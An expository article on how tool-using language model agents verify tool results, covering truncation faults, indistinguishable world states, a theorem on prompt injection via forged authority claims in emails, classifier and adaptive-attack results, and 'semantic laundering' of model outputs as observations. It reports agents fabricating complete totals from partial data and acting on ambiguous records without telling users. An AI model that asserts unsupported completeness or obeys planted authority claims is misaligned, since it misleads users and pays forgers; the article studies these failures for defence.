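# How tool-using language model agents verify information from their environment

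## How an agent learns about the world through tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its information about the world comes from training, which stops at some date. A model can therefore name the capital of the United States, but it can't give the current time or a company's earnings from last quarter. Developers get around this limit by giving the model tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model writes the function calls and their arguments. Some tools bring in information from the environment (a clock, a weather service), some change the environment (posting a message), and some only calculate. Many do more than one of these. A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, can read stored rows, insert new ones or compute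 a square root.

An agent is a model plus the software that connects it to its tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". The harness, or runtime, builds the prompts, executes the tool calls and keeps track of the conversation.

### The agent loop

The steps below follow Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page that the AI company publishes for developers.

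1. The runtime sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. A short schema describes each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies, either with text for the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments.
3. The runtime runs the operation: a database query, a web request, a file read.
4. The runtime appends the output, called the tool result, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
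5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, or until something else stops it, such as a length limit.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls a shell tool with the command "cat README.md", which prints the file. The runtime runs the command, adds a record with the same call identifier and the file's text, and queries the model again. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so the model has access to the README only as text in the current prompt. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and the model continues from that list.

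The model receives a tool's schema and the returned result, but never the tool's code. It also never runs anything itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", because the runtime can refuse a call, delay it or cut it off partway.

### A formal version

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions in terms of Σ*, the set of all finite strings of text.

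- A **tool** is a named function from strings to strings, tool_t : Σ* → Σ*, where t is the tool's name.
- The **core** is a function, possibly a random one, that maps a transcript h to an output string y and a set of tool calls. Each call is a pair (t, x) of a tool name and an input string.
- An **agent** is a core together with a set of tools it may use. At each step the core processes the transcript and emits y, and the results of its calls join the transcript for the next step.
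- A **trace** is the sequence of steps ((y⁰, T⁰), (y¹, T¹), …, (yⁿ, Tⁿ)). Each Tʲ lists the calls of step j as triples (t, x, r): the tool, the input and the result.

Defining a tool as a function is a simplification. Strictly, a function always gives the same output for the same input, but a database may not, because r depends on the rows stored at the moment of the call as well as on x. The formalism doesn't represent those rows. The core receives only h, and apart from what people type, information about the present state of the world enters h only through the strings r.

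### One query, from the stored rows to the context

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke tools on purpose to see how agents would react. One agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750. A truncated read had returned half of the rows, and the agent had added up only those.

Suppose the rows are in the orders table of a company database, and a manager asks an agent for total revenue. A fault at any of six points could lead the agent to a total of 32,000.

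Errors can start in the source, before an agent queries it. If a branch office hasn't uploaded its orders, for example, the orders table is incomplete. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) gives two similar cases from business databases, a column that went out of use last quarter and a question that the stored data cannot answer. In both cases, a query can still run and return a plausible number.

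Errors can also come from the query, which the model writes. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, imagine an analyst who wants to find the region that earned the most per active customer, on average, in the previous quarter, leaving out trial accounts. A query can compute total revenue instead of the average, include the trial accounts or use the wrong kind of quarter, and still run without an error. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 100 database questions. With plain prompting, 84 of its queries ran, but only 20 returned the reference answer. Of those 20, 11 came from a computation that failed validity checks, so the right answer was partly luck. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) reports a worse case. An agent used a text function in a way its database did not support, and the database returned an empty string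 instead of the expected error. The query matched zero rows, and the agent told the user "no data found". In the revenue example, a stray filter on one region could lead to the same false report.

The service is the program that runs the query and prints the outcome as text. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) audited a research assistant for a historical archive that held 4,772 documents dated 1920. Its search tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)", with no sign of the other 4,752. The system also numbered documents and page scans separately, and almost every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item. An agent that mixed them up got a success code and the wrong page. An orders service would produce the 32,000 in the same way if it returned its first page of rows without indicating that there was a second.

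Network faults are usually easier to notice, because a timeout or a "503 service unavailable" reply reaches the model as an error message indicating that the rows are missing. But a timeout doesn't show whether the operation ran. Joshi's own runtime reported a command as timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and completed its effect on the system. This hardly matters when the agent is reading revenue, but an agent making a payment might send it again.

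The runtime can lose data even when every earlier stage worked. Tool results can be very long, so many runtimes shorten them. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this loss in an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux system records. Its runtime cut long results at a fixed length, which damaged 3,827 of 11,189 results. One field reached the model in 99.3% of the calls they examined, while another field in the same results reached it in only 4.7% because it came later in the text. The largest prompt filled just 5.75% of what the model could accept, so lack of space did not cause the loss. Sehgal and colleagues also point out that a run log normally records what reached the model but not what the tool produced, so nobody can find the loss by reading the log. The formal definitions above don't account for this loss either, because they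 put nothing between the tool and the core. In practice, the runtime can change the string a tool returns before the core receives it.

A cut does less harm when the agent has another way to find the answer. When Sehgal and colleagues reintroduced the faulty slicing in a controlled test, the agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 with the repaired version, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. The culprit in that test was the busiest process in the records and also appeared in other tables, whereas a missing order usually appears nowhere else.

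How an agent handles a truncated result depends partly on whether the runtime marks the cut. The benchmark *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) limits results to 100,000 characters but lets the agent page through the rest. In the coding-agent records that *TurnCost* (2026) examines, truncation markers appear in 518 of 56,164 results. When the marker came with advice, such as to narrow the search, the agent's next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the marker had no advice.

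Finally, the model has to read the result. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with questions about long structured results from real web services. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 77%, and accuracy generally fell as the results got longer. Those models are now old, but *TABVERSE* (2026), which includes the newer GPT-5.2, still reports small errors in sums and counts, caused by models skipping rows or counting them twice. In the tests by Kate and colleagues, every model handled filtering and totals better when it wrote code to process the data than when it answered directly.

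The agent could also query the database for the sum. The query returns one number, so the runtime has nothing to truncate and the agent has no column of figures to misread. But the agent never sees the rows, so a wrong filter is harder to spot.

### Four questions about one number

A manager who reads "total revenue: 32,000" might want to know whether the agent called the database, whether the result came unaltered from its source, whether it is true and complete, and whether the agent reported it faithfully. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, as a few variants of the example show.

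| What happened | Call happened | Result unaltered | Result true and complete | Reported faithfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows leave the database, software on the way drops half, and the agent reports 32,000 | Yes | No | No | Yes, as to the sum |
| The service returns only its first page, and the agent reports 32,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as to the sum |
| All rows arrive, the agent skips some, and it reports 32,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
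| The agent makes no call, guesses, and reports 48,750 as the database's figure | No | No result | No result | No |

The top row is the case Kaynar and colleagues recorded, because their test software degraded the result between the tool and the agent. In the bottom row, the total is correct but nothing supports it.

In the table, whether a result counts as unaltered depends on which source is meant. This result is unaltered if the source is the orders service, but not if it is the database, because the service dropped rows. "Reported faithfully" also fits the number in the agent's answer better than the full sentence. The sum of 32,000 is a grounded claim because it follows from the rows in the recorded result, but Kaynar and colleagues still count the answer as a fabrication because it asserts a wrong total as fact. The words "across all rows" also go beyond the agent's evidence, since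 it had no confirmation that it had all the rows.

Whether a result is complete depends on what the manager asked. If the manager asked for the company's revenue, a query with a stray region filter gives an incomplete answer, even though it returns every matching row.

The agent itself mainly needs to know whether the result is true and complete, because its next step depends on that. It can usually assume that a call happened once a result comes back, though the command that outlived its timeout is an exception. Before retrying a call that changes something, the agent needs to know whether the first attempt happened.

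The user often sees only the final message, so they first need to know whether the agent made the calls it describes and reported the results faithfully. A user who trusts the operator (whoever runs the agent) can check both in the operator's trace. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a runtime that signs a receipt for each call, so that software can compare the agent's statements with the receipts. Truth and completeness probably matter most to the user, but a faithful report can still be false or incomplete, for example if the agent saw only half of a table.

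An outsider may trust neither the agent nor its operator. For example, a bank may use the revenue figure to decide on a loan, while the company that wants the loan may also run the agent. Grigor and colleagues treat the machine's operator as the main adversary, who can swap the model, change inputs, invent outputs or withhold unflattering ones. The bank therefore needs evidence, independent of the operator's word, that the call took place and that the result is what the source sent. Cryptographic proofs about traces can provide some of this evidence, but the scheme of Grigor and colleagues assumes that each outside service follows its specification. If the specification of the orders service allows it to return only the first page, the proof can be valid and the bank will still read 32,000.

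## What an agent cannot tell from its tool results

The agent reported 32,000 because the orders service returned only the first page of results. It would have received the same text if the table had held only those rows, so it can't detect the missing rows by rereading the result or running the same query again.

Two states of the world are **indistinguishable** to an agent if every check available to it gives the same results in both. This depends on the agent's tools. The two states above are indistinguishable only to an agent that can't run a query counting the rows in the table. Some tools also behave partly at random, so *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires only that every permitted read return results with the same probabilities in both states, whatever the agent has read so far.

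Accurate tool results can still mislead an agent if they leave something out. In one of the study's examples, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search tool returns only the first match. The agent sees one reservation whether one or two people with that name have booked. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 36 models went ahead in 80% of runs when one record matched and in 79% when two did. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs with a hidden second record, but never when the tool listed both records or gave a count of two.

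### The argument from a shared observation

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider cases where someone lies. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in an agent's inputs, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Their example is an email requesting a travel refund, with a claim that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the department head really did approve it. The agent can't tell this from the wording, because a false claim can be worded exactly like a true one.

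The paper's appendix states this as a theorem. Let w be a state of the world and a be an action, in this case paying the refund. After running its checks, the agent has an observation O(w) = (z(w), u(w)), which includes the conversation history, the agent's memory and all tool results. Here z is the information that the checks verified, and u is everything else in the observation. The argument has four premises.

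1. The agent's choice depends only on its observation. A policy π(o, a) gives the probability that the agent takes action a after observing o.
2. In some state w⁺, the action is appropriate. The department head did approve the refund.
3. In another state w⁻, the action is inappropriate. An attacker can produce the unverified part, u(w⁻), by changing only inputs under the attacker's control, and nothing in z(w⁻) rules it out.
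4. Both states give the agent the same observation, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) = o.

Since the agent observes o in both states, it pays with the same probability p = π(o, a) in both. It wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p in the legitimate state and wrongly pays with probability p in the deceptive one. These two error probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An agent that always pays on this observation never turns away a genuine claim, but it also pays every forger who sends the same email. An agent that never pays avoids paying forgers but refuses every genuine claim that produces this observation.

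Premise 1 holds for any agent whose model receives only a transcript, however capable the model is. A better model might choose p more sensibly or run a check that a weaker one would miss, but it can't make p differ between two states that produce the same transcript.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested whether extra reasoning could get around this limit. In 40 tasks, three teams committed, reverted and re-applied changes to a shared parameter, and a model had to work out which version was current. It solved all 40 when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, three different histories produced the same log. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes then gave between 12 and 17 correct answers, none significantly better than the one in three expected from guessing. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. Heng also proves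 that when k states look alike and each needs a different action, no policy can guarantee a success rate above 1/k. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) shows that a supervisor who sees only the agent's text faces a similar limit.

It is harder to say how often premises 3 and 4 hold together. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment, but their abstract suggests that an adversary can always construct a context in which a blocked action looks legitimate. They support this with an informal argument that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each verification mechanism covers only some of them. The argument is plausible for a general assistant that reads any email and can do most things its user can. It is weaker for an agent that only issues refunds, because a designer can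 list the few claims that matter and provide a check for each. The paper also has a corollary covering every set of checks the agent might have, but it assumes the point in dispute, that each set leaves at least one indistinguishable pair.

### When the two states differ slightly

Genuine and forged messages rarely produce exactly the same observations with exactly the same probabilities. Forgers might write at night more often, for example. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the probability distributions of the agent's observations in the legitimate and the deceptive state. The **total variation distance** between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set R of observations:

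TV(P⁺, P⁻) = sup |P⁺(R) − P⁻(R)|, taken over all sets R.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose the agent acts exactly when its observation falls in R. It wrongly refuses with probability 1 − P⁺(R) and wrongly acts with probability P⁻(R), so

sum of errors = 1 − (P⁺(R) − P⁻(R)) ≥ 1 − TV(P⁺, P⁻).

An agent can't get below this bound by randomizing either. Rigollet and Hütter's lecture notes, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), prove that the bound is exact. The agent reaches it by acting whenever the observation is more likely in the legitimate state than in the deceptive one.

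A weak trace therefore helps only a little. If 30% of forged emails and 10% of genuine ones arrive at night, and nothing else differs, the distance between the two distributions is 0.2 and the two error rates still sum to at least 0.8. An agent that refuses every email that arrives at night rejects 10% of genuine claims and pays 70% of forged ones.

Zhao and colleagues use the same distance to show what an added check can do. A check can be an extra line in the prompt, a gate in front of the tool call or a separate verifier. If the two states are indistinguishable, a check reduces action by the same amount in both, unless it adds a read the agent didn't have before. They tried a prompt line that told agents to ask the user when a description fits more than one record. Most agents became over 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one record. With the first-match tool,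 however, every agent acted about as often with one record as with two, and the two rates differed by no more than 9 points.

### The refund email with numbers

Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails claiming that a refund was approved, and 2% of them are forgeries. The agent can't tell from the text which ones are forged. The company has a separate approval system, which returns "approved" for 99% of the genuine claims and 1% of the forged ones.

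| Approval system returns | Genuine | Forged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved" | 9,702 | 2 | 9,704 |
| "Not approved" | 98 | 198 | 296 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,704 emails with an "approved" result, 2 are forgeries. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(forged | approved) = (0.02 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0002.

A single query that returns "approved" reduces the chance that the email is forged from 2% to about 0.02%. About a third of the emails that return "not approved" are genuine, so an agent that refuses them all turns away 98 people in every 10,000 whose department heads did approve. The two error rates, 0.01 each, sum to 0.02. No rule for acting on this check can achieve a lower sum, because the total variation distance between its results for genuine and forged emails is 0.98.

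Now suppose the agent instead replies to the email and asks the sender to confirm the approval. A genuine sender will say yes, and so will a forger. If both say yes with the same probability c, then

P(forged | yes) = 0.02c / (0.02c + 0.98c) = 0.02.

The c cancels, so the chance of forgery is still 2% after the answer. A tenth confirmation wouldn't change it, and neither would a call to a phone number printed in the email, though the longer transcript may look more convincing. The forger decides how closely to imitate a genuine sender, but a careless one might reply too slowly or get a detail wrong, which would be evidence of forgery.

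The approval system helps only because forgers rarely get an "approved" result from it. If a forger could write to its records, the chance of a forger getting that result might rise from 1% to 99%, and an "approved" result would again leave the chance of forgery at 2%. A second source therefore helps only if access to the first doesn't also give the forger control of the second.

### Whether deception leaves traces

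One could object to premise 4 that lies usually differ detectably from the truth. Developers sell and publish classifiers on this assumption, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of them, Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails that they built. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which either asserted that somebody had already authorized the assistant to act or made a neutral request, for example that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained the usual vocabulary of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions.

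AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen authority-asserting email higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

The experiment is good evidence that the two classifiers rely on injection vocabulary and miss false claims of authority. It doesn't show that the emails are indistinguishable, because the two versions have different words in them. Someone could probably train a classifier to spot claims of prior authorization, but it would also flag the email from an employee whose department head really approved the refund. The theorem is about pairs like that, in which a true claim and a false one use the same words, and the experiment didn't include any.

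In another part of the experiment, agents failed even though they had all the information they needed. The researchers gave the emails to two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. In one condition, the user had asked only for a summary, so the models should not have sent any replies. Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that asserted authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. Because the user's instruction was in the context, better judgment could have prevented these errors without any new check.

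Some defences do find traces of an attack. *SIEVE* (2025) describes one that stopped every attack in three categories of a benchmark and let through 2.5% in a fourth. Most of its failures were cases where the user told the agent to follow an outside document and the attacker had replaced the whole document. The genuine text was not in the agent's context, so the defence had nothing to compare the forgery with. According to the paper, even the user might not be able to identify the genuine version.

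Past traces are also a poor guide to future ones, because attackers adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's original emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. An automated attacker that could revise its emails after each failure succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. *APEX* (2026), reviewing rule-based defences, notes that rules strict enough to be safe forbid work that the user intended.

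### Acting without certainty

The theorem's two error probabilities are each calculated within one state, so they don't depend on how common each state is. An agent that pays every emailed refund request always pays forgeries and never refuses genuine requests, so its error probabilities are 1 and 0, which sum to 1 as the theorem requires. But if only 2% of the emails are forgeries, the agent is right 98% of the time.

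Whether the email is enough evidence to pay a claim depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a wrong payment loses the company $300 and a wrong refusal costs $20 in staff time. With a 2% chance that paying is wrong, paying on the email alone has an expected cost of 0.02 × 300 = $6, while refusing has an expected cost of 0.98 × 20 = $19.60, so the agent should pay. For a $50,000 claim, the expected cost of paying on the email alone rises to $1,000, so the agent should refuse. If the separate system returns "approved" for that claim, the expected cost of paying falls to about $10, which is less than the cost of refusing, so the agent should pay.

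The weak point in this calculation is the 2% forgery rate, which will rise if people learn that the agent pays small claims without checking. At 10%, paying the $300 claim costs $30 on average and refusing costs $18, so refusing becomes the better decision even though no individual email has changed.

Besides paying or refusing the refund, the agent may be able to hold it and ask the department head, which might be acceptable whether or not the email is genuine. Heng proves that a policy can always choose a valid action exactly when, for each observation, all the states that could produce it share at least one valid action. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a similar limit for systems that must decide which actions to permit, and its solution is likewise to permit only actions that are safe under both hypotheses. Holding the refund takes time,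 and an agent that has to finish the job with no person available may not have that option.

When an action is reversible, it seems easier for an agent to act, tell the user about its doubt and undo the action if the user objects. When Zhao and colleagues made an action reversible, agents that had held back became more willing to act. But of the 12 agents that acted on one record when the tool had counted two, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of those runs. When an agent doesn't mention the other record, the user has no reason to ask it to undo the action.

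### Adding a check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that more verification can remove the ambiguity. If a trusted verifier correctly reports whether the action is appropriate, the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. They suggest checking cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, asking the user, or comparing the claim with outside records.

An agent needs little information to tell look-alike states apart. Heng shows that with k such states that each need a different action, a hint of b bits allows a guaranteed success rate of at most 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉. For two states, one bit is enough, such as whether the department head gave approval, but it is hard to get that bit from a source the forger can't reach.

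Zhao and colleagues modified a simulated shop from tau-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, by adding a second customer with the same name and postal code as the person making the request. The shop's original lookup tool returned whichever customer came first in its records. When that was the wrong one, 13 agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then wrote a lookup that asks for a street address and returns an account only if the address matches. With this lookup, agents never changed the wrong account and completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when the shop had only one customer of that name.

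The zero follows from the tool's design only for truthful users who know their address. An impostor who also knows it gets the same response as the real customer, so the new check removes one pair of indistinguishable states but leaves another, rarer pair. This supports a modest version of the claim that attackers can always find a context that works. Any practical set of checks will probably leave some pair of states that the agent can't tell apart, but how much this matters depends on how hard it is for an attacker to create the deceptive state and how much damage would follow.

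### The sceptic's argument

Philosophers have a more general form of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, an entry by Comesaña and Klein, defines a sceptical hypothesis by two conditions. If it were true, a person would not know some proposition, and the person could not distinguish it from a situation in which they do know it. The standard example is Descartes' evil demon, which can deceive a person about almost anything. The sceptic then argues that:

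1. anyone justified in believing they have hands is also justified in believing that no demon is deceiving them about it;
2. nobody is justified in believing that no demon is deceiving them, since everything would seem the same if one were;
3. so nobody is justified in believing they have hands.

In a more ordinary case from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a parent at a zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". They could be mules that the zoo has disguised, and their appearance is no evidence against this, because disguised mules would look the same. Dretske concluded that the parent can know that the animals are zebras without knowing that they aren't disguised mules, so the first step fails. One reply is that once somebody raises the possibility of mules, the parent is no longer justified in believing either claim.

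The refund email is more like the zebra case than the demon case, because a forger usually controls only some of the checks a person could make, while a demon controls them all. An agent that suspects that its whole environment is a simulation is in a position more like that of the demon's victim. The sceptic's advice to suspend judgment is also less neutral for an agent than for a philosopher, because withholding payment is itself a decision, and the wrong one if the claim is genuine.

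Fallibilism is the view that no belief ever has conclusive support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, most epistemologists are fallibilists, and they tend not to be sceptics about knowledge. An agent that pays a refund despite a 0.02% chance of forgery is likewise acting without conclusive support. Fallibilism alone doesn't settle how small that chance has to be, which in the refund case depended on the costs.

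The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. The share must be well above half but need not be 100%. A policy of paying after an "approved" result does well by this standard, because it is right 9,702 times out of 9,704. In earlier work, Goldman held that a perceiver needs to distinguish the truth only from relevant alternatives, which don't include demons. Forged approvals are relevant because they arrive in real inboxes.

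However, that record depends on both the policy and the company. If the same agent moves to a company where a forger controls the approval system, it will see the same transcripts and pay the forger. Critics of reliabilism make a related point with the "new evil demon problem". A demon's victims have the same experiences as everyone else, so their beliefs seem just as justified, yet the process that produces those beliefs is unreliable. The agent therefore can't establish its own reliability from its transcript. Someone with access to information outside the transcript has to compare the agent's past payments with what department heads actually approved, and do so again when the agent moves to a new company.

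## Which tool results count as evidence

Suppose the refund agent has two tools for checking whether the department head approved a payment. One looks up the decision in the approval system. The other sends the approval email to a second language model and asks whether the approval is genuine. Both can return "approved", and the runtime adds either result to the transcript in the same way. But only the first result depends on what the department head did, since the second is based on the email, which a forger may have written.

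Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that agent software commonly confuses how information arrived with why anyone should believe it. They call the result **semantic laundering**, in which a statement with little support gains the status of an observation by passing through a tool call.

### The risk expert

Their main example is an agent that runs on GPT-5 mini and has a tool named risk_expert, which only calls another model, GPT-5.2. When the agent uses the tool to check a task, the tool sends the task's description to GPT-5.2 with an instruction to assess the task's risk. If GPT-5.2 answers "High risk", the runtime stores the answer under the role "tool", as it would store a database row, and prompts GPT-5 mini to suggest an action. Neither model has looked anything up. If an auditor later asks why the agent postponed the task, the trace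 shows only that an expert tool rated it high risk.

Developers build agents this way. *Agents as Tools*, a page in the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, recommends the pattern because each specialist agent can have its own instructions and tools.

Romanchuk and Bondar define the **warrant** of a statement P, meaning whatever supports it, as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

Here O is the set of observations behind P, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from O to P. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. A rule is validated if its correctness has a basis outside the model, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Sending the task description to GPT-5.2 adds neither, so by this definition the tool call gives "High risk" no more support than it would have had as the first model's own guess.

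The formal definition of laundering is slightly off. It describes a statement whose warrant goes from weak to strong without any step that adds an observation or a rule, but only such a step can increase warrant. The definition works if "strong" means the status the software assigns to the statement.

To prevent laundering, Romanchuk and Bondar divide tools into three classes.

- An **observer** reads the state of the outside world, as a sensor or a database query does. Its results can serve as observations.
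- A **computation** tool transforms existing observations by a fixed procedure, such as sorting or filtering. Its results can also serve as observations.
- A **generator** produces new statements, as a language model does. Its results can't serve as observations.

### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem says that in most current agent software, circular justification is inevitable. It has three assumptions.

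1. The agent's statements and its tools' results belong to the same set P, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
2. The software accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever class of tool produced it.
3. A function A gives each statement in P a status, which determines whether the agent may assert it outright, may assert it only with conditions or must decline to answer. Statements written by models can influence this status.

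The proof follows one statement around a loop.

1. The agent's model produces a statement p₁, such as "Task X is risky".
2. A tool passes p₁ to a second model, which returns p₂, "High risk".
3. By assumption 2, p₂ counts as an observation.
4. By assumption 3, p₂ helps to set the status A(p₁).
5. Both statements belong to P, and the same kind of process produced them.
6. A model's output has therefore helped to license a model's output, which is the circularity the theorem predicts.

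The proof shows that the software permits circular justification, which is weaker than showing that it is "inevitable" in every decision. Under Assumption 3, model-written statements can influence a status but don't have to. The proof also needs a generator tool, which isn't among the assumptions, and an agent whose only tool is a database query has no such loop. The code for the risk expert contains no function A. It adds the text to the context, and how much weight the text gets depends on the first model. How much weight agents give to other models' answers is an empirical question.

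The fifth step is the most doubtful, because two statements of the same type can come from different information. If two doctors examine the same patient, both give opinions, but the second opinion isn't circular if the second doctor knows something the first doesn't.

### The Gettier problem

Romanchuk and Bondar describe semantic laundering as a version of the Gettier problem built into software. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* quotes a much older case from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara. People looking for water on a hot day see a mirage and take it for water. When they reach the spot, they happen to find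 water under a rock, so their belief was true only by luck.

Something similar can happen with the risk expert. Suppose the second model answers "High risk" because the task description sounds alarming. The task is risky, but only because its sole supplier went bankrupt yesterday, and neither model had access to that information. The agent then reaches a true conclusion for a reason unrelated to the bankruptcy.

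This is a Gettier case only if the agent was justified in trusting the tool. The answer had almost no warrant under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, so it was an ordinary lucky guess. But if the agent's other tools are reliable databases, it may have had good reason to trust a tool result, which brings the case closer to Gettier's. The comparison also doesn't cover cases where the second model is wrong, because a Gettier belief has to be true.

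An out-of-date record can still produce a Gettier case, although Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that separating the three classes of tool removes the conditions for one. Suppose a department head approves a refund on Monday, withdraws the approval on Tuesday and restores it on Wednesday, but the approval system misses both changes. An agent that then queries the system reads "approved". The tool is an observer and the agent has good reason to trust it, but the answer is right only by luck.

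### A second model as a witness

People learn most of what they know about history and science from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares hearing that your team won last night from a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter with hearing it from a stranger. You are clearly justified in believing the friend, but it is less clear whether you are justified in believing the stranger. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt.

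Even by the stricter reductionist standard, a second model's answer can be evidence if someone has checked its past answers against the facts. Romanchuk and Bondar rule this out by refusing to count "stochastic generation" as a validated rule. But a tester can establish from outside that a model is right about, say, 95% of drug interactions. Doctors treat laboratory results as evidence even though the tests also have known error rates.

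Testimony may give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teacher tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, as the textbooks say, though she doesn't believe it. Her pupils can apparently learn the fact from her anyway. Philosophers dispute such cases, but if Lackey is right, a model's statements may also give a hearer knowledge, even if the model doesn't know or believe anything.

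How much a second answer adds depends on how independent it is. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely in advance. If their errors are independent and both answer yes, then

P(yes is correct) = 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

If the second model is a copy that always repeats the first one's answer, the probability stays at 0.80. For two models trained on much of the same text, the value is probably somewhere in between.

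Anthropic sells a tool of this kind, in which a cheaper model consults a stronger one partway through a task. The stronger model reads the whole conversation but has no tools, so it can't make observations of its own. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The advice clearly helped, but that doesn't make it evidence for the answers. Much of the gain may have come from better searches, which would have produced new observations through the cheaper model's own tools.

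Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, also shows that the theorem's assumptions don't fit every runtime. The tool returns advice in its own result type, and the suggested instructions tell the cheaper model to give the advice serious weight but to adapt if a primary source contradicts a specific claim.

The second model in the refund example is in a worse position because its training ended before the department head made a decision, and it sees only the email. If forged and genuine emails have the same wording, the model's answer leaves the chance of forgery at 2%, just as asking the sender to confirm did. A general record of accuracy doesn't help, because nothing the model has access to depends on whether this approval took place.

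### Tools that don't fit their class

Observer tools can return false or partial results, as when the orders service returned only its first page or when nobody has updated a database since last month. Many observers also return testimony. For example, the approval system contains the word "approved" because somebody entered it.

A tool that fetches web pages gives an agent direct evidence of the pages' contents, but not of the events they describe. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses sets of pages about invented subjects to test whether models recognize this difference. In one set, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of a place called Veramoor, but the citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. An agent that fetches five of these pages learns their contents accurately, but its only evidence for the year is still that one guess.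 Jiao and colleagues call a report testimony if its source established the fact directly, and hearsay if it passed through somebody who didn't.

The researchers then made 100 pairs of page sets, all in the same neutral wording. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages had one shared origin or two independent ones. GPT-5.5 presented the claim as established for 4 of the 100 sets with one origin and 93 of the 100 with two. GPT-4o, an older model, did so for all 200 sets. Only 3 of the 12 models changed their answers decisively when the links changed.

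Computation tools have a related weakness: they carry errors in their input through to their output. Suppose a second model guesses that a task has a 40% chance of failing, and a calculator multiplies this by a possible loss of $31,000. The result, $12,400, is arithmetically correct and looks like a measurement, but it is no better supported than the 40%. If the runtime labels results only by the tool that produced them, this figure can count as an observation even though it rests on a guess.

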